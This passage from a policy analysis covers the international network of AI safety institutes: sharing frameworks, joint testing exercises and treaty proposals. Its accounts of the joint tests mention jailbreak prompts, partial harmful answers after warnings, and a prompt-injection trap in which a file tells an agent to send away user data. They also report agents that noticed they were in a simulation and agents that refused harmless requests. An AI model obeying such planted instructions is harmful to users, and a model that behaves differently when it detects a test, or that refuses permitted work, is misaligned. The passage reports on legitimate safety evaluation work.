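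What could such an associate safely work on? Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then compared four areas of work:

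- **Verification:** methods for checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model
- **Protocols:** agreed procedures and best practices
- **Infrastructure:** shared computers and software for safety research
- **Evaluations:** methods for testing models

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols easier areas for cooperation than the other two. Writing a protocol mostly means organizing shared knowledge, so neither side has to reveal much. Evaluations can be more dangerous because a test of cyberattack skills may expose sensitive information, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can also help a rival improve its own. The researchers still did not rule out cooperation on evaluations, and they thought tests for false or biased content were much less sensitive. They assessed the risks of each area but did not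 try to measure the benefits.

On this reasoning, a Chinese associate could help write rules for reporting test results but should stay out of joint cyber or biological testing. The Network's July 2026 guidance falls between the two, because it is a protocol but its most detailed advice is about getting better performance out of models. China can read the published text anyway, so the risk is in what experts might reveal while drafting it.

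The three analyses of China may be right, but they are not three separate judgements. Guest worked on both the IAPS proposal and the CnAISDA study, and Singer worked on both the CnAISDA study and the paper about rivals.

Politics is the larger obstacle. Singer and colleagues noted that the US had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist, and that members of Congress had proposed limits on joint AI research with China. But Singapore had already worked with the same academy on red teaming. Cooperation through individual members may therefore be more realistic than a seat for China, which was not among the ten members UK AISI listed in July 2026.

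### AI companies

The IAPS scheme would make AI companies observers. Adan and colleagues wanted companies' expertise on evaluation methods, model documentation and similar matters, but feared they would gain too much influence. The Network could bar companies from the working group that sets its priorities, or require them to submit their views through a formal consultation. It could also admit only companies that kept the safety commitments they had made at the White House and in Seoul, which would give others a reason to keep theirs. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models.

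In practice, companies take part without any formal status. They attended the San Francisco meeting in 2024 and the Seoul meeting in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute credited discussions with industry for some of the open questions it published in February. For the Network's research agenda, NIST also listed $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, a non-profit collaboration between leading AI developers and philanthropic donors.

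If the CSIS rule that influence follows contribution also applied to observers, the companies with the best models and the most money could gain a large say in how governments test those models. This is a reason to apply the rule only to governments.

### Regional institutes and civil society

Most countries will never be able to test the latest models themselves, so one option is to pool resources by region. Ziosi and colleagues listed the "potential formation of regional AISIs" among the subjects their Oxford workshop discussed. The Future Society thought the EU's membership could be a model and wanted the Network to work with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Adan and colleagues also liked the idea, because it would be wasteful for every country to build an institute just to join.

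An African institute of this kind could belong to the Network alongside Kenya, as the EU does alongside France. It would add one participant to meetings instead of dozens, which partly answers the worry that a larger Network would be slower. There might still be delays, because the region's governments would first have to agree on a position. Security would also be a concern, since anything the Network sent to the institute could reach many governments. The institute could start as an associate and work on tests in African languages, which would require little secret information.

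A country or region joining the Network would also need trained people. *AI Safety Institutes* recommends lending experts to developing countries and sharing technical tools with them. Both can begin before a country or region joins, without giving it a vote or access to confidential results.

Civil society groups need less from the Network than governments do. The Future Society wanted them involved to hold the institutes to account and speak for the public, and New America had called for wider dialogues for similar reasons. Civil society groups were present in San Francisco and again in Seoul, but the mission statement gives them no formal role, so the members can choose which groups to hear. If the Network published a draft and set a deadline for comments, any group could respond. This would add some weeks, but nobody would have to see confidential test results.

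## What members should share, and what the Network cannot compel

Most of the Network's confidential material comes from the British and American institutes. By late 2024, AI companies were giving them early access to some models, along with technical details that most other members did not see. In the mission statement, members promised to share only "as appropriate", so the two institutes had to judge for themselves what to pass on.

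The two institutes had reasons to withhold information. Companies gave them access voluntarily and could stop if their secrets reached competitors. A leak could also do direct harm, for example by showing attackers how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack. But if the two institutes shared nothing, the other eight members would have to repeat their work or trust their judgment.

### Thurnherr's framework

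Thurnherr turned this trade-off into a short procedure for the two institutes. An official first considers whether sharing a piece of information would do any good, for instance by building trust, adding to other members' capacity or helping members agree on methods. If so, the official answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" to two more questions:

1. Is the information sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable AI or increase national security risks?

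| | Leak harmful: no | Leak harmful: unclear | Leak harmful: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary: no** | Share | Decide case by case | Withhold |
| **Proprietary: unclear** | Decide case by case | Decide case by case | Withhold |
| **Proprietary: yes** | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

"Withhold" means only that an institute doesn't share the information with the Network as a whole. It could still share it with a trusted ally, as the British and American institutes did when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites those tests as proof that institutes can share such information across borders.

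Thurnherr sorted fourteen kinds of information into three classes. The "No Brainers", which the institutes should share by default, are lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as the British institute's Inspect.

The "Gray Area" covers unfinished research, forecasts of what AI will be able to do, detailed evaluation methods, and most test results for released models. The "High Trust" class covers access to unreleased models, pre-release test results, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and company secrets such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

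Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it breaks into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Other institutes would benefit from knowing this, because people in their countries may soon be using the model. But the developer has not announced what the model can do, and a rival could use the result to learn how far behind it is. The institute therefore withholds the result from the Network.

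After the release, anyone with access can try the model, so its abilities are less secret. The company may still object if a government circulates an unflattering result, so the first answer becomes "unclear". The second answer depends on how much detail the institute sends. The score alone would help an attacker little, but the prompts and tools used to produce it could help a lot. The institute might therefore send the score with a general description of the test and withhold the prompts.

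The ratings are Thurnherr's own judgement, and the procedure leaves little room to weigh the drawbacks of sharing against the benefits, because a single "yes" is enough to withhold something, however useful it would be to others. For example, if thieves stole a powerful model, every member would want to know quickly, yet detailed incident reports are in the High Trust class. Thurnherr allows that institutes could share less detailed reports.

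Thurnherr also reasons from the interests of Britain and the United States, the two countries that hold the information. A Kenyan official might start instead from what Kenya needs to know before people there use a model. Withholding a result disadvantages Kenya, but the framework counts that disadvantage only if it also affects British or American goals.

### Early access and secure channels

Adan and colleagues at IAPS considered giving the whole Network access to models before release, but decided that the risks outweighed the benefits for now. Shared access could let more institutes test models early enough for the results to be useful, and companies could deal with all the institutes under one set of procedures. However, technical details could help others copy a dangerous system, and some members had weaker cybersecurity than the British and American institutes.

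They also doubted that companies would agree. A company might be happy to show a model to an institute with no regulatory power but not to the EU AI Office, which can enforce the law. Companies probably cooperated with the UK and US partly because they were based there and those governments could put pressure on them, whereas the Network had no similar leverage.

IAPS suggested secure channels for information that members did want to exchange, citing as a model the Financial Action Task Force, which helps national financial intelligence units exchange information securely. A more developed Network could also have a central clearing house. For the most sensitive work, such as methods for testing national security risks, Adan and colleagues preferred to limit sharing to institutes whose countries already exchanged intelligence.

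The comparison with finance is limited because banks are legally required to report suspicious transactions to the financial intelligence units, whereas AI companies mostly chose to open their models to the institutes. A secure channel makes interception less likely, but an institute would still need permission to pass on a company's secrets, and those secrets could still leak from a poorly secured office. The channel would help most with Gray Area material that an institute is free to share but afraid of leaking. In February 2026, the members still listed as an open question what information evaluators should share.

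### What members exchanged in the joint tests

The Network's joint testing exercises are the best public evidence of what members share. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced each member's role in the three exercises and found no others published by October 2026. Sumaya Nur Adan was also the lead author of the IAPS commentary.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
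|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| **Leaders** | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
| **Other participants** | Unnamed members gave "input" | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | For fraud and data leaks: one closed and one open model, both unnamed |
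| **Subjects** | Academic knowledge, false answers, languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; cybersecurity |

In the first exercise, a pilot, the American institute ran a test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The main lesson came from NIST, which reported that small differences in how institutes ran a test could change the result.

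This makes sharing harder than Thurnherr's classes suggest. If small differences matter, an institute that receives a score also needs to know the exact test settings that produced it. For a test of dangerous abilities, those settings may be what the sender most wants to protect.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests in the second exercise. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

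A language model also graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, the reviewers disagreed with the model more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%.

The third exercise, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested each AI agent on 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send away the user's private data.

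The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open one about 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools badly, so these figures don't measure only danger. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation. The two models used as graders gave different verdicts from people on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient.

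In all three exercises, the members exchanged both what Thurnherr calls No Brainers and what Thurnherr calls Gray Area information. The testing software and scoring standards were No Brainers, while the results and detailed methods fell in the Gray Area. Perhaps the most sensitive item was a cybersecurity benchmark that France had developed internally and contributed to the second exercise.

The published accounts describe no exchange of company secrets or early access to models. Seah and colleagues did not name their closed model, but gave no sign that it was unreleased. The exercises therefore stayed within the limits that IAPS recommended. They show that members can work together on low-risk material, but not whether members would warn each other about a dangerous model before its release.

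Taking part in the joint testing exercises did not always mean having access to the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles.

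Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommended that each participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the work, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. This is a much smaller request than early access for everyone. With an open model like Llama, the main obstacle is computing power, and no company has to give permission.

### How much the Network's lack of power matters

The Network cannot make a member join a test or a company hand over a model. Most of its members have little more power at home. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI and gives the British institute the lowest mark, "failing", for its ability to correct or stop the systems it tests. The institute cannot demand information, require changes to a model or block a release, and nobody has to tell Parliament if a company refuses access.

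Rost also wrote that US withdrawal from joint testing had made the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". The only source Rost cites for this is a 2025 statement by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, about the British institute's change of name.

The participant lists partly support Rost. The US helped lead the first exercise, but neither Vij and colleagues nor Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), lists it as a participant in the second. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the US gave some input on the second exercise's cybersecurity analysis, though they rated the evidence for this as low. UK AISI's list for the third exercise does not include the US.

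But the US did not leave the Network. According to the Australian department, an American representative attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, where the members published the results of the third exercise. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December and contributed to the consensus the members published in February 2026. "Nominal" therefore fairly describes the American role in joint testing during 2025, but not the Network's work as a whole. The members have apparently published no joint test since July 2025, which is stronger support for Rost.

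A broader complaint is that almost all international work on AI safety is voluntary. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026), which summarises discussions at a February 2026 meeting of governance specialists, describes a "voluntarism problem": there is no comprehensive treaty, no way to enforce commitments, and no independent international body able to check whether countries and companies keep them.

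Participants in the same discussions partly defended voluntary work. They pointed out that cybersecurity governance had matured over decades of cooperation, which led to shared ways of classifying vulnerabilities and a habit of exchanging information. They thought this habit had lasted better than any single set of rules.

Voluntary technical work may also keep companies and governments involved. IAPS expected companies to make fewer testing agreements if they knew that institutes would share the results widely. The US government says that CAISI will use the Network to advocate for US interests. A government that takes part on those terms seems unlikely to accept binding duties to the other members.

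This argument is a good defence of the Network's work on methods, where nobody has much to lose. It is weaker for testing dangerous models, because a company is most likely to refuse a test when it expects a bad result. The cybersecurity example also took decades, which is a long time when AI testers are already struggling to keep up.

### A treaty with the power to stop development

Scholefield and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite of a voluntary forum. They reviewed earlier plans for international agreements and recommended a treaty under which a network of AISIs could have dangerous development stopped. It would work as follows:

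1. The institutes set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, and revise it over time.
2. Developers above the threshold let AISIs or other public bodies test their models during development, with access to some or all of the models' inner workings.
3. The institutes decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may require the developer to provide evidence that it is.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, the governments that signed the treaty make sure that development pauses.

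Separate audits would cover each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Governments could check compliance by tracking chip sales, monitoring data centres remotely and inspecting them.

This would solve the problem of access, but the US and China would need to sign. China does not belong to the Network, and the US has preferred voluntary standards there. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public and policymakers may first have to see the risks differently. They suggest starting with measures such as compulsory incident reports, which could build support for a treaty.

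The institutes would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question that IAPS wanted to keep out of the Network. Their tests may not be ready for this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. In the third joint exercise, automated graders often disagreed with people, which would make them a poor basis for halting a project worth billions of dollars. The treaty's tests would go much deeper than that exercise, but the treaty's designers would still need to say how certain an institute must be before it calls for a pause.

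### Do institutes still depend on goodwill?

The EU AI Office already depends less on voluntary access to models than the other members do, because it has a legal right of access. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also allows the European Commission to fine developers of the largest models from August 2026. However, Rost found that the Act's implementation was uneven in early 2026, with delayed standards and many national authorities not yet in place, although the Commission supervises the largest models.

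As IAPS noted, a home government can apply pressure, so cooperation in the US never depended purely on goodwill. A government can do this even if its institute has no regulatory powers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but Rost notes that it gives nobody authority over releases. The UK government had proposed a law on frontier AI, but Parliament had not passed one by early 2026.

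These changes weaken one of Thurnherr's reasons for secrecy. Thurnherr expected institutes to worry less about losing companies' trust once they could compel companies to share information. But the risk of leaks would remain. Laws that force companies to disclose secrets also often require officials to keep them confidential, so an institute with new legal powers could learn more about a model and still be unable to tell the nine other governments in the Network.
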